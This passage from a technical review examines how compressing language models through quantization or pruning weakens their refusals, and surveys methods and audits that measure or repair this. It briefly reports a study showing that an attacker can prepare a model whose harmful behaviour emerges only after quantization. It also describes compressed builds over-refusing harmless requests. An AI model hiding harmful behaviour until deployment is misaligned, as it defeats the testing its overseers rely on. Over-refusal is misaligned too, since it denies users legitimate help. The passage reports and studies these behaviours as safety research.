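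The evidence against squared error is stronger than the evidence against output-based measures. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) compressed only the fine-tuning update. They could isolate it because they trained with LoRA, which freezes the base model and stores the update in a separate pair of small matrices per layer, called an adapter. At about one bit per value, they compared equal precision everywhere with an allocation that minimizes squared error. The allocation had a lower relative error (0.54 against 0.56) but kept only 3% of the improvement on math problems from training, while equal precision kept 86%. The allocation had removed whole rows that were small but important, as water-filling does when the importances are wrong.

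Another of their experiments complicates the case for preserving updates. They trained an adapter on math questions, each paired with the worked solution to a different question. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. When they compressed the adapter heavily, accuracy rose to 82.9%, higher than before training. An update can contain damage as well as improvement, so a measure that preserves the whole update also preserves the damage.

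### Toward the aligned model, away from the base model

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety*, compare the models' predictions instead of their weights. Later versions of the paper call the method Contrastive Alignment Quantization. Its loss has one term that pulls the compressed model toward the aligned model and another that pushes it away from the base model:

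L = KL(p_aligned ‖ p_compressed) − α·KL(p_base ‖ p_compressed).

The pull uses only the 500 tokens to which the aligned model assigns the highest probabilities, out of a vocabulary of about 128,000 for LLaMA 3.1. The push uses the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the aligned and base models. Within each set, the method rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Wee and colleagues set α to 0.75.

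A two-token example shows what the push adds. Suppose that at the start of a reply the aligned model opens a refusal with probability 90% and an answer with probability 10%, while the base model refuses only 20% of the time:

| Compressed model | Probability of refusal | KL from the aligned model | KL from the base model | Loss L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 90% | 0 | 1.36 | −1.02 |
| Closer to the base model | 80% | 0.037 | 0.83 | −0.59 |
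| Further from the base model | 97% | 0.053 | 2.31 | −1.68 |

Ordinary KL divergence ranks the compressed model that refuses 80% of the time above the one that refuses 97%. The contrastive loss reverses this order, as intended.

The loss also ranks the 97% build above an exact copy of the aligned model. Wee and colleagues mistakenly write that the full-vocabulary version, with α at 1, is lowest when the compressed model matches the aligned one exactly. In the example, the loss falls without limit as the probability of an answer approaches zero. Because a perfect copy doesn't minimize the loss, it isn't a distortion measure in Shannon's sense. It rewards a build for exaggerating whatever alignment training changed, which may be welcome on harmful requests but could mean more refusals on harmless ones.

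In practice the method has limited freedom to exaggerate because it doesn't retrain the weights. It builds on OSTQuant, which spreads outliers with matching pairs of matrices, and uses the loss only to choose those matrices. GPTQ then does the rounding. The danger still showed up in the experiments. At α = 1, perplexity reached about 69,000 without token selection but stayed at 8.43 when 500 tokens were selected.

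Wee and colleagues tested the method with weights and activations both at 4 bits, a demanding setting. They measured safety with SafetyBench, a test with 11,435 multiple-choice questions. OSTQuant is the natural baseline because it uses the pull without the push. The scores, in percent correct, were:

| Model | Base model | Original | OSTQuant | Contrastive Alignment Quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
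| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 50.3 | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 42.7 | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 61.9 | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.1 | 59.8 | 57.1 | 57.8 |

On LLaMA 3.1 8B, the push recovers about half of what OSTQuant lost. It also beats KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, which scored 58.0. It raises perplexity slightly, from 8.29 to 8.41, and lengthens compression on one A100 processor only from 22 minutes to 26. On Qwen2 7B, the gain is 0.3 points, which is less than the sampling error of a single score on a test of this length.

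The LLaMA result may somewhat overstate the method's benefit. The researchers tried several values of α and several numbers of tokens on this model, using the same benchmark, and the settings they adopted gave the highest score. Values of α from 0.1 to 0.5 gave scores between 58.1 and 58.7, which are still better than OSTQuant's, but by about one point instead of 2.6.

It is also unclear how much the gain has to do with refusal. The calibration sample is 128 Wikipedia passages, so the push away from the base model reflects every difference between the two models on encyclopedia text. Wee and colleagues say the method helps most with offensiveness and illegal activities, the categories closest to refusal training. But in their results for LLaMA 3.1 8B, the largest gain over OSTQuant is 8.4 points in privacy and property, compared with 2.8 for illegal activities and 1.2 for offensiveness. The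 base model also scored higher than the aligned model on offensiveness, 69.4 to 56.8, so moving away from the base model does not always lead toward a better score.

A multiple-choice score shows whether a model can pick the safer answer, which is different from refusing a harmful request. Wee and colleagues argue that the two go together, but Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) report an exception in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*. Their GPTQ build of Llama 3.1 8B scored 34.7% on SafetyBench, down from 76.5% for the original. Its share of harmful replies on Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 requests that a model should refuse, rose only from 6.1% to 6.7%. Wee and colleagues' paper includes only one test of written replies, which uses Qwen2 7B and harmful requests from the AdvBench collection, and it shows the results in a chart without giving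 refusal rates in the text.

### Keeping sensitive weights at 16 bits

Al Hakim and colleagues derive the extra weight from harmful prompts, which comes closest to adding an H_safety. For each weight θ they compute

score(θ) = I_safe(θ) − β·I_general(θ).

I_safe is the average squared gradient of the loss on 128 examples from AdvBench, and I_general is the same quantity on ordinary instructions. Each approximates the diagonal of a Fisher matrix. Subtracting I_general from I_safe singles out weights that matter more for safety than for ordinary instructions. The method adds a similar score for social bias, keeps the weights with the highest totals at 16 bits and quantizes the others to 4 bits with AWQ.

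In the main experiments they kept 60% of the weights at 16 bits. This brings the rate to 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, before counting the record of which weights are protected. AWQ alone, their baseline, uses about 4. For Llama 3.1 8B the results were:

| Build | Approximate bits per weight | Harmful replies, Do-Not-Answer | Harmful replies, HEx-PHI | Safe replies to harmful requests in Korean |
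|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 6.1% | 9.7% | 15.2% |
| LLM.int8() | 8 | 5.6% | 8.7% | 13.3% |
| AWQ | 4 | 6.0% | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| 60% of weights protected | 11.2 | 4.3% | 7.3% | 66.1% |
| 20% of weights protected | 6.4 | 4.8% | 6.7% | not reported |

The protected builds gave fewer harmful replies than both AWQ and the original. But AWQ had not made this model less safe on the two English tests, so protection had no damage to prevent there. LLM.int8(), which quantizes nearly everything to 8 bits, also stayed close to the original, at a lower bit rate than the build with 60% protection.

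The Korean result is the hardest to interpret. It is unclear why a build that leaves most of the original's weights untouched would give more than four times as many safe replies. Such a large change in behavior does not count as preservation. A comparison with a build that protects a random 60% of the weights would show how much of the effect depends on which weights are protected.

The choice of scoring rule did not have a consistent effect. Al Hakim and colleagues also tried the rule from Q-resafe, a method for repairing quantized models that the next section describes. With 60% of the weights protected, this rule led to fewer harmful replies on Do-Not-Answer (3.8%) but more on HEx-PHI (8.3%). Other researchers reserve extra precision for selected channels of the key-value cache. That approach depends on where refusal is located, so this report covers it with the evidence on that question.

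### Pruning that depends on the prompt

Unlike the methods described so far, dynamic pruning can skip different channels for each prompt while the model runs, so it can treat harmful prompts differently from harmless ones. It keeps all the weights in memory, so it saves computation but not storage.

Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, do this with Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning. They start from an existing method, Probe Pruning, which sends a small part of the input a few layers ahead to estimate which channels matter. Channel k gets the score

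I_k = ‖X_k‖² · √(Σ_i |W_ik|⁴),

where X_k holds the channel's activations and W_ik is the weight that connects it to output i. This resembles Wanda's score, but it rates a whole channel at once. Ordinary Probe Pruning removes the channels with the lowest scores.

Patel and colleagues add a safety check in three steps:

1. Before deployment, they run ordinary text, harmless prompts and harmful prompts through the model and record how active each channel is on each set.
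2. During use, they compare the channel activity of the current input with the records for harmless and harmful prompts, using KL divergence. If the input looks more like the harmful prompts by a set margin, a gate opens.
3. When the gate opens, the method reserves places for the channels that were most active on harmful prompts. It fills the remaining places by score.

The reserved channels can make up 30% of the layer. If a layer has 1,000 channels and the method prunes 30% of them, 700 remain. With the gate open, 300 of those are the most active ones on harmful prompts and 400 are the next best by score. The number of channels is the same either way, so the protection costs little computation beyond the check itself. (As printed, the paper's formula for the gate would open it for harmless prompts, but the accompanying description makes the intention clear.)

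At 30% pruning, Llama 2 7B Chat refused 57% of prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak-style requests, compared with 38% under ordinary Probe Pruning and 32% under random pruning. For the other two models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, refusal rates were 37% and 13% higher in relative terms than with ordinary Probe Pruning.

A higher refusal rate could mean that the model refuses more prompts of every kind. The researchers also report how accurately the model decides which prompts to refuse, with the unpruned model's score set to 100%. At 30% pruning, Llama's accuracy rose from 62% to 74%, and the rate at which it wrongly accepted prompts fell from 31% to 25%. The paper's text and table give somewhat different numbers for these rates, but both favor the new method. The improvement is therefore not just a general reluctance to answer, though a quarter of the decisions were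 still wrong.

Patel and colleagues also scored the toxicity of the replies. On Llama 2 7B Chat, toxicity peaked at 0.044 with Probe Pruning and stayed near the unpruned model's 0.0075 with their own method. They caution that heavy pruning can lower toxicity simply by making the text flat and less coherent.

The gain is better supported than the explanation for it. Patel and colleagues assume that the channels most active on harmful prompts include those that produce refusals. But a channel can be active on harmful prompts because it is active on all prompts, or because it helps the model understand the request. The two baselines cannot distinguish between these possibilities, but a test that reserved the channels most active on harmless prompts could.

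The gate is another weakness. The method has to recognize a harmful prompt before it can protect the refusal, and attackers write jailbreaks to look harmless. Probe Pruning also chooses what to prune for a whole batch of prompts at a time, 20 in these experiments, so a single harmful request among harmless ones might not open the gate.

### Repairing safety while quantizing

All the methods so far start from an aligned model. But companies often train such a model further for their own task, which can weaken its refusals even if the new data is harmless. A faithful compressed copy keeps this weakness. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses quantization to undo it.

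Tan and colleagues derive the weight from the model's activations. In an aligned model, harmful and harmless requests produce clearly different activations, and further training blurs the difference. Before that training, they fit a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to each layer of the aligned model. The probe computes w′h + b from the activations h, and the sign of the result indicates whether the request is harmful. At every layer, the probes classified more than 90% of requests correctly.

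The method then quantizes the further-trained model. It adjusts two things in each layer: how to scale the activations and where to clip the weights. The objective depends on the type of request:

- For a harmless request, it minimizes the squared error in the layer's output, as usual.
- For a harmful request, it minimizes λ·ln(1 + exp(−(w′h + b))), where h now comes from the quantized model.

The penalty for harmful requests is small when the probe clearly classifies the request as harmful and grows when it doesn't. Without the factor λ, the penalty is 0.13 when w′h + b is 2, 0.69 when it is 0 and 2.13 when it is −2. For harmful requests, then, the method measures error by where the request falls relative to the probe's boundary, not by how closely the compressed model matches the original.

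Tan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, mixed with harmful examples that made up between 0% and 20% of the data. They then measured how often the model gave harmful replies to requests from AdvBench. Averaged over the mixtures, the rate was 37.3% without any defense, 7.6% with their method, Q-realign, and 12.7% with the best competing defense, PTST, which trains without a safety prompt and adds one during use. Accuracy on MMLU was 47.2% with either defense and 47.9% without one. With 10% harmful data, Q-realign reduced the rate from above 60% to 4.0% on Gemma 2 9B and 5.8% on Qwen2.5 7B.

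The method requires little extra computation because the model would be quantized anyway. For a 7B model, it takes about 40 minutes and 7 GB of memory on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. It uses 150 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones, and doesn't need model answers to any of them. It also requires an intact aligned model to train the probes on.

The main results are for 8-bit weights and activations, where quantization itself does little harm. At lower precision, with 10% harmful data, the method works less well:

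| Weights and activations | Harmful replies | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| 8-bit weights, 8-bit activations | 8.7% | 47.8% |
| 4-bit weights, 16-bit activations | 13.6% | 45.4% |
| 4-bit weights, 4-bit activations | 2.9% | 28.4% |

The last row has the fewest harmful replies because the model has nearly stopped working. Random guessing on MMLU gives 25%, and Tan and colleagues describe the model's replies as less coherent. They saw a similar collapse when they calibrated on harmful requests alone, which removes the reconstruction term. Extra weight for safety needs to be balanced against preserving the model's general ability, and a low rate of harmful replies means little without a check that the model can still answer. A check for over-refusal would matter too, since a model that refused many harmless requests could still do well on both measures in the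 table.

*Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* (Le, 2026) proposes repairing LoRA adapters on 4-bit models by projection, which means identifying a set of directions associated with safe behavior and keeping only the part of the adapter's change that lies within them. Le gives no results for this approach. The closest evidence comes from Tan and colleagues, who tested an earlier projection method, SafeLoRA, as a baseline at full precision. It lowered the average rate of harmful replies only from 37.3% to 30.5%, so finding the right directions is evidently hard even before quantization.

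## The case for testing every compressed model directly

Matching the original model's outputs and weighting errors by safety both rely on a number computed during compression to keep the compressed model safe. Supporters of direct testing consider such numbers too unreliable. They think the only way to find out whether a compressed model still refuses harmful requests is to send it some and examine the replies. Ferrara (2026) argues in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that a safety evaluation is valid only for the exact version tested. Because laws such as the EU AI Act increasingly rely on evaluations, Ferrara would require every evaluation to name the configuration that users will get.

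Deliberate sabotage is another reason to test the compressed model itself. Egashira and colleagues (2024), cited by Kadadekar, showed that an attacker can prepare a model whose harmful behavior appears only after quantization, so tests of the original would not reveal it.

A supporter of direct testing can still use a distortion measure to guide compression, much as audio engineers used masking thresholds while continuing to run blind tests.

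### Stable quality, fewer refusals

Kadadekar examined the common shortcut of testing a build's safety only if its quality looks poor. The audit covers 51 combinations of model and format. The six models come from four families and have one to seven billion weights. Most builds use GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. A GGUF format name such as Q4_K_M includes the nominal number of bits. Five other builds use 4-bit AWQ, and six use 4-bit GPTQ.

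Each build answered 735 prompts that tested quality and 468 that tested safety. The three quality scores were BERTScore, which compares a reply's meaning with that of a reference answer, ROUGE-L, which compares their wording, and a measure of coherence. For each model, Kadadekar correlated quality with safety across its builds. In each of the 36 pairings of a quality score with a safety score, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others.

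This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because each model has fewer than ten builds. If quality and safety were unrelated, all six models would share a sign in only about one pairing in 32, so chance alone would produce mixed signs in nearly every pairing. The result is a good reason not to infer safety from quality, but it doesn't show that the two move in opposite directions in any of these models.

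The individual builds are more persuasive. Kadadekar calls a build a "hidden danger" if its quality is at most 2 points below the baseline's while its refusal rate is at least 10 points lower. The baseline is the 16-bit model or, where that is missing, the most precise build available. Nine builds met this definition:

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
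|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds are in this table. A tenth build, Mistral 7B in Q2_K, just missed the quality threshold, and its refusal rate was 11.4 points lower. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5 1.5B lost both quality and safety, so a quality check would have caught them.

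An eight-point increase in BERTScore is suspicious, since rounding a model's weights is unlikely to improve its answers that much. The replies had evidently changed in some way that raises the score. A distance metric such as KL divergence might have detected the change, but none of the three quality scores compares a build's replies with the original's. The audit is therefore strong evidence against substituting quality scores for safety tests, but it doesn't show whether a distance metric could do better.

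The size of the losses also depends on how one labels the replies. By the judge model's labels, the largest change in refusal was 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. Both changes are large, but smaller than the 62 and 68 in the table, which probably come from phrase matching. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 142*, which describes the same 51 builds, warns that phrase matching can miss up to 71 points of refusals. For Q3_K_S, the judge's labels show no change above 8.2 points, which would leave the Llama 1B build below the ten-point threshold. Kadadekar reports that relabeling by a second judge left all ten classifications unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with the Q3_K_S figure.

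### The same number of bits, different results

Kadadekar also rejected builds that failed the safety tests or the judge's cross-check, whether or not their quality had held. The results by format were:

| Format | Builds | Hidden or nearly hidden dangers | Rejected | Largest change in refusal, by the judge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
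| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 2 | 3 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 3 | 4 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 4 | 5 | 51.4 |

Q4_K_M, AWQ and GPTQ all use about 4 bits per weight, but refusal changed roughly twenty times as much in the worst AWQ and GPTQ builds as in the worst Q4_K_M build. The AWQ and GPTQ builds also did far worse than the nominally 2-bit ones. A rule based on the number of bits would therefore have approved many builds that it should have rejected.

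The compression method's name does not reliably predict the effect on safety either. In tests by Al Hakim and colleagues, AWQ hardly changed how often Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies, but Kadadekar's audit found heavy losses with AWQ. Those losses may be due more to the small models, or to how these particular builds were produced, than to AWQ itself. The audit includes no model above the 7B class, so it provides little evidence about larger ones.

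### Four warning signs that failed

Kadadekar looked inside 17 models, the AWQ and GPTQ builds and their 16-bit originals, for a warning sign that might serve where quality scores fail.

Neither changes in the model's uncertainty about its first token nor changes in its confidence separated the dangerous builds from the others. The refusal direction barely moved. In every build, even those that had lost more than half of their refusals, its cosine similarity to the original model's direction stayed above 0.97, an angle of less than 15 degrees. But cosine similarity ignores how far a harmful prompt moves the activations along the direction, so a build could keep the direction and still respond to it more weakly. Kadadekar leaves the direction's magnitude to future work.

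The last probe measured rounding error in "safety-associated" neurons, the 5% in each layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Their error was 1.39 times that of other neurons, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. This supports the concern that ordinary compression damages safety behavior. But the ratio was about the same in dangerous and harmless builds, so a developer could not have used it to decide which ones to reject. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 146* concludes that damage to these neurons is necessary but not sufficient for a loss of refusals. However, the data can't show that it is necessary, because every build had the damage.

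The experiment tested so few builds that it could have missed a moderately useful signal. Still, justifying a measure that penalizes error in safety-associated neurons would require evidence that lower error preserves more refusals, and this experiment provides none.

### A screen based on how refusals begin

One simple check did work on these builds. Many chat models open nearly all their refusals with the same few words. In the dangerous builds these openings became more varied, and the refusals that remained were longer. Kadadekar turned this into a score, the Refusal Template Stability Index, from the changes in four features:

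- the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening;
- the number of different openings relative to the number of refusals;
- the entropy of the openings, which is higher when refusals are spread evenly over many of them;
- the average length of a refusal in tokens.

The index scales the size of each feature's change to a number φ_i between 0 and 1 and takes the weighted sum Σ w_i φ_i, where w_i is proportional to the feature's correlation with refusal loss. Llama 3.2 1B quantized with GPTQ scored 0.43. The share of its most common opening had fallen by 34 percentage points, and its refusals were 68 tokens longer on average.

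With a cutoff of 0.10, the index classed 23 of the 45 compressed builds as low-risk and flagged the other 22 for full safety testing. Those 22 included all nine hidden dangers and the near miss. The best single feature, the variety of openings, caught nine of these ten builds. The change in refusal rate caught eight, which is odd because a large change in refusal is part of the definition of a hidden danger. The two figures probably use different labels.

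Kadadekar derived the weights from the same 45 builds, so the perfect score is biased upward. Recomputing the weights with each build left out in turn gave the same result, but the features and the cutoff had already been chosen using all the builds. Even without this bias, detecting ten out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 163* leaves testing on new model families to future work.

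Computing the index also requires the build's replies to harmful prompts, so it is a short safety test that helps decide which builds need a longer one. Banterhearts' *Deployment safety notice* uses it this way for a GPTQ build of Qwen2.5 1.5B, which had the highest score of all, 0.79, and whose refusal rate had fallen from 99% to 47%. It says the score doesn't prove the build unsafe, but advises against deploying the build without direct safety tests.

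### No method is safest for every model

If one compression method were reliably the safest, developers could choose it and test less. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, found no such method. The revised version of their study covers 66 quantized variants made with six methods. The first version shows how the ranking can reverse between models. A judge model rated the replies to 1,067 difficult safety questions, and the share of safe replies was:

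| Build | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK, which leaves the most important weights unquantized, was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. Llama replied safely more often when quantized to 2 bits with AQLM than to 4 bits with QuIP#.

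Five linguists also labeled the replies of four Llama versions, which makes this study's labels more reliable than most. They rated as unsafe 7.4% of replies from the original, 7.8% from the 4-bit QUIK build, and 13.5% from the 2-bit QuIP# build. The figure was 37% for the fourth version, an "abliterated" Llama with its refusal direction removed. This version showed that the test could detect a failure, as the clips with artificial noise did in Johnston's listening test. The judge model agreed with the linguists on 92% of replies.

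However, the abliterated model scored 73.9% on SafetyBench's multiple-choice questions, the same as the original. A direct test therefore has to examine the model's written replies.

An earlier study was more favorable to quantization. Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Compressed Trust*, compressed three models with 13 billion weights and scored them from 0 to 100 on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy, fairness and ethics. Quantizing a model to 8 bits, which halves its size, lowered its score by less than 3 points on every measure, while pruning half of its weights lowered it by more than 5 points on at least three. The 4-bit versions of Llama 2 13B Chat also scored no more than 5 points below the original. One GPTQ version scored 76 on ethics, compared with 54 for the original, partly because evasively worded prompts misled it less often. *Compressed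 but Compromised?* likewise found that light pruning and quantization down to 4 bits made models more resistant to jailbreaks.

At 3 bits, the AWQ build of Llama 2 13B Chat lost only 3 points on MMLU but about 10 in fairness. The GPTQ build lost about 8 points on MMLU and about 50 in toxicity. It answered 80% of the toxicity prompts, while the more precise versions answered between 10% and 60%. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the build losing its ability to follow instructions, since it did not follow a system prompt telling it to avoid toxic content.

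They also made several 3-bit and 4-bit builds with the same method and settings but different random calibration samples. With GPTQ, scores for fairness, ethics and resistance to misleading examples could vary by more than 5 points at 4 bits and by as much as 15 at 3 bits. MMLU scores did not predict the variation. This is the best argument for testing every build, not just every method, because a safety result for one GPTQ build may not hold for another.

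### Repairing a build that fails

When a build fails its safety test, the developer can choose another format or repair the build. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to repair it, but first measures how much quantization weakens safety. Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 0.3% of harmful instructions before quantization. After 4-bit quantization with three methods that involve training, it complied with 17% to 42%, even though the training data were harmless dialogues. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, was 6.65 before quantization and changed by at most 0.25.

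Most of this damage probably comes from the additional training rather than from rounding. With QLoRA, the worst of the three methods, the rate was 42.3% at 4 bits and 41.7% at 8 bits. If rounding were the main cause, 8 bits should have done much less harm than 4.

Q-resafe repairs a build in four steps:

1. It gives each prompt to both the original and the build. It marks the original's reply, y⁺, as preferred and the build's reply, y⁻, as rejected.
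2. It scores each weight by |w · ∂L/∂w|, a rough estimate of how much the loss L would change if the weight became zero. It selects the highest-scoring weights, 60% of them by default, and repeats the selection from time to time.
3. It trains a small update, restricted to the selected weights, that makes the preferred replies more likely and the rejected ones less likely.
4. It rounds the update to the build's number format and adds it to the quantized weights.

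The training uses direct preference optimization. If Q₀(y) is the probability the build gave to a reply before the repair and Q(y) is the probability during it, the loss for one prompt is

−ln σ(β[ln(Q(y⁺)/Q₀(y⁺)) − ln(Q(y⁻)/Q₀(y⁻))]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β controls how strongly the loss responds. It starts at 0.69. With β = 1, doubling the probability of the original's reply and halving that of the build's own brings it down to 0.22. No one has to judge which reply is safer, because the method always prefers the original's.

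For the 4-bit Llama model and harmless dialogues, the results depended on the share of weights that the repair could change:

| Share of weights updated | Compliance with harmful requests | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | – |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 |

The repair recovers nearly all of the lost refusals. But the table doesn't support Chen and colleagues' claim that identifying safety-critical weights is essential. They cite the first row, where the method makes no repair at all, and the best result comes from updating every weight, which requires no selection. The safety comes from the training, which selection makes faster. Ordinary preference training on the same build did about equally well, with 2.4% compliance for both methods, but took 3.8 GPU-hours instead of 1.2.

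It is also doubtful that the selected weights are specific to safety. When the prompts are harmless dialogues, the score reflects how much a weight matters for ordinary replies. Comparing them with a random 60% of the weights would show whether choosing weights by score makes a difference.

The repaired model complied with 5.9% of harmful requests at 3 bits and 12.4% at 2 bits. Compliance also depends on the data used for quantization. With ten examples designed to make Llama more compliant, quantization methods that train on their data raised its compliance by up to 83 percentage points. Q-resafe limited the increase to 13 points, which is much better but still far from the original model's behavior.

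Supporters of a safety-weighted objective reply that repair doesn't make the compression method account for safety, so every new build may need another round of training. They also object that repair requires a carefully chosen set of prompts, whereas the contrastive method of Wee and colleagues needs only Wikipedia passages. Q-resafe weakens the second objection, since it worked with harmless dialogues and no human labels, but its results with harmful examples show that someone still has to check the data. Chen and colleagues themselves call building safety into quantization-aware training a promising alternative. Both approaches produce a new build, which a supporter of direct testing would test again.

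### What a test costs and what it misses

Testing a small model takes little compute. Kadadekar spent about 35 GPU-hours generating safety replies and 15 having the main judge label them, or about one GPU-hour for each of the 51 builds. Making each AWQ or GPTQ build took about as long. Xu and colleagues offer an audit that takes 35 minutes. Computing YAQA's sensitivity matrices can take far longer. Human labeling takes far more work. The linguists in Kharinaev and colleagues' study made over 20,000 ratings to cover four models.

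The number of prompts limits what a test can establish. If a build refuses all of n harmful prompts, its true failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That limit is 3% for 100 prompts, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. Small changes are also hard to tell from noise, so it helps to compare the build with the original model on each prompt and to include an 8-bit build for reference.

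Adding more prompts of the same kind to a test doesn't reveal behavior the test doesn't cover. Ferrara found that compressed models could pass refusal tests and still produce unprompted stereotypes in about a quarter of their open-ended answers. Attackers also look for prompts that no test includes.

The operator's settings also affect whether a model refuses. Chen and colleagues attacked the uncompressed Llama 2 7B Chat by changing only how the software picks tokens, and it complied with between 18% and 30% of harmful requests, compared with 0.3% in the standard test. The 4-bit AWQ build complied with 30–42% under the same attack. Xu and colleagues found that compressing the key-value cache can also remove refusals. A test of the weights alone would miss these effects, so the test has to use the same cache format and sampling settings that users will get.

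## Whether the size of the error predicts changes in refusal

The size of the rounding error predicted changes in refusal poorly in Kaya's tests of three small chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B. The study compares each original model with several compressed versions and with copies that contain artificial errors of the same size as the rounding error. If larger rounding errors reliably changed refusal more, a developer could set a limit on the error and skip most safety tests.

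### Flips without a shift

Every build answered the same prompts as its original, under greedy decoding. In the forced-start test, the models received 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. Kaya took these tokens from a copy of the model with its refusal direction removed. A model can still refuse after such an opening, and the test measures how often it continues to comply. In the free-start test, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote their replies from the beginning. A judge model decided whether each reply did what the request asked.

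Kaya first measured how much the labels change when nothing important has changed. Running the same original twice gave identical text. An 8-bit build, which predicts text almost exactly as well as the original, still reworded most replies. These are the forced-start results, where a positive shift means more harmful replies:

| Model | Flips at 8 bits | Shift at 8 bits (points) | Flips at 4 bits | Shift at 4 bits (points) |
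|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | +6.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | −1.6 |

None of the 8-bit shifts differs significantly from zero, although up to a tenth of the labels changed. Kaya attributes the flips to greedy decoding. After a compliant opening, many replies are close to the boundary between continuing and refusing, so a tiny error can change an early token and therefore the rest of the reply. At 4 bits, 104 of Llama's replies flipped, 52 in each direction. With random sampling, two runs of the uncompressed Llama disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, about as many as flipped at 4 bits.

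A single flip is therefore weak evidence that compression has damaged a model's safety. Someone who wants a faithful copy would still count flips, but Kaya judges each build by comparing its shift with that of the 8-bit build.

### Two shifts with opposite signs

The judge found that the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful replies 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original, an increase of 6.2 points. Kaya also labeled 400 pairs of replies by hand across the three models, without knowing which build had written which. In those labels, Qwen's increase was 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33. The two estimates differ mainly because the software cut replies off after 128 tokens, when many of Qwen's replies had opened with something like a refusal and were just starting to comply. The judge tended to count a reply only if it contained the harmful content itself,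 while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it. Both methods show an increase, but its size is uncertain by a factor of three.

Llama 3.2 3B changed in the opposite direction, and only in the free-start test. The original complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts and the 4-bit build with 34.8%, a drop of 10.3 points before rounding. The build stopped complying with 54 prompts and started complying with 13. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% compared with 9.5% for the original. The build therefore seems to refuse jailbreak-style prompts more often in general, rather than recognize harm better.

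Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either test. On an earlier set of 200 jailbreak prompts, its 4-bit build had complied 10 percentage points more often than the original. On the 400 new prompts, the difference shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Llama's shift also shrank, from 14.5 points to 10.3, but remained significant.

The models that lost the most predictive quality did not shift the most. Kaya measured this loss as the increase in average negative log-probability per token on the original model's own replies to harmless prompts. Llama's 4-bit build lost 0.038 nats, the least of the three models, yet had the largest free-start shift. Qwen2.5-3B lost 0.144 nats in the default 4-bit format and 0.265 in MXFP4, but its forced-start shift in MXFP4 was only −0.7 points.

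### Errors of the same size in a different pattern

A 4-bit build adds one particular error E to the weights, and countless other errors have the same size. Perhaps any disturbance that large makes Llama refuse more and Qwen2.5-3B refuse less. To find out, Kaya built uncompressed copies with four kinds of artificial error:

- The shuffled error contains the same values as E, but in a random order within each group of 64 weights.
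- The Gaussian error is random noise with the same norm as E in every row of every matrix.
- The mirrored error is −E, so every weight moves by the same amount as in the real build but in the opposite direction.
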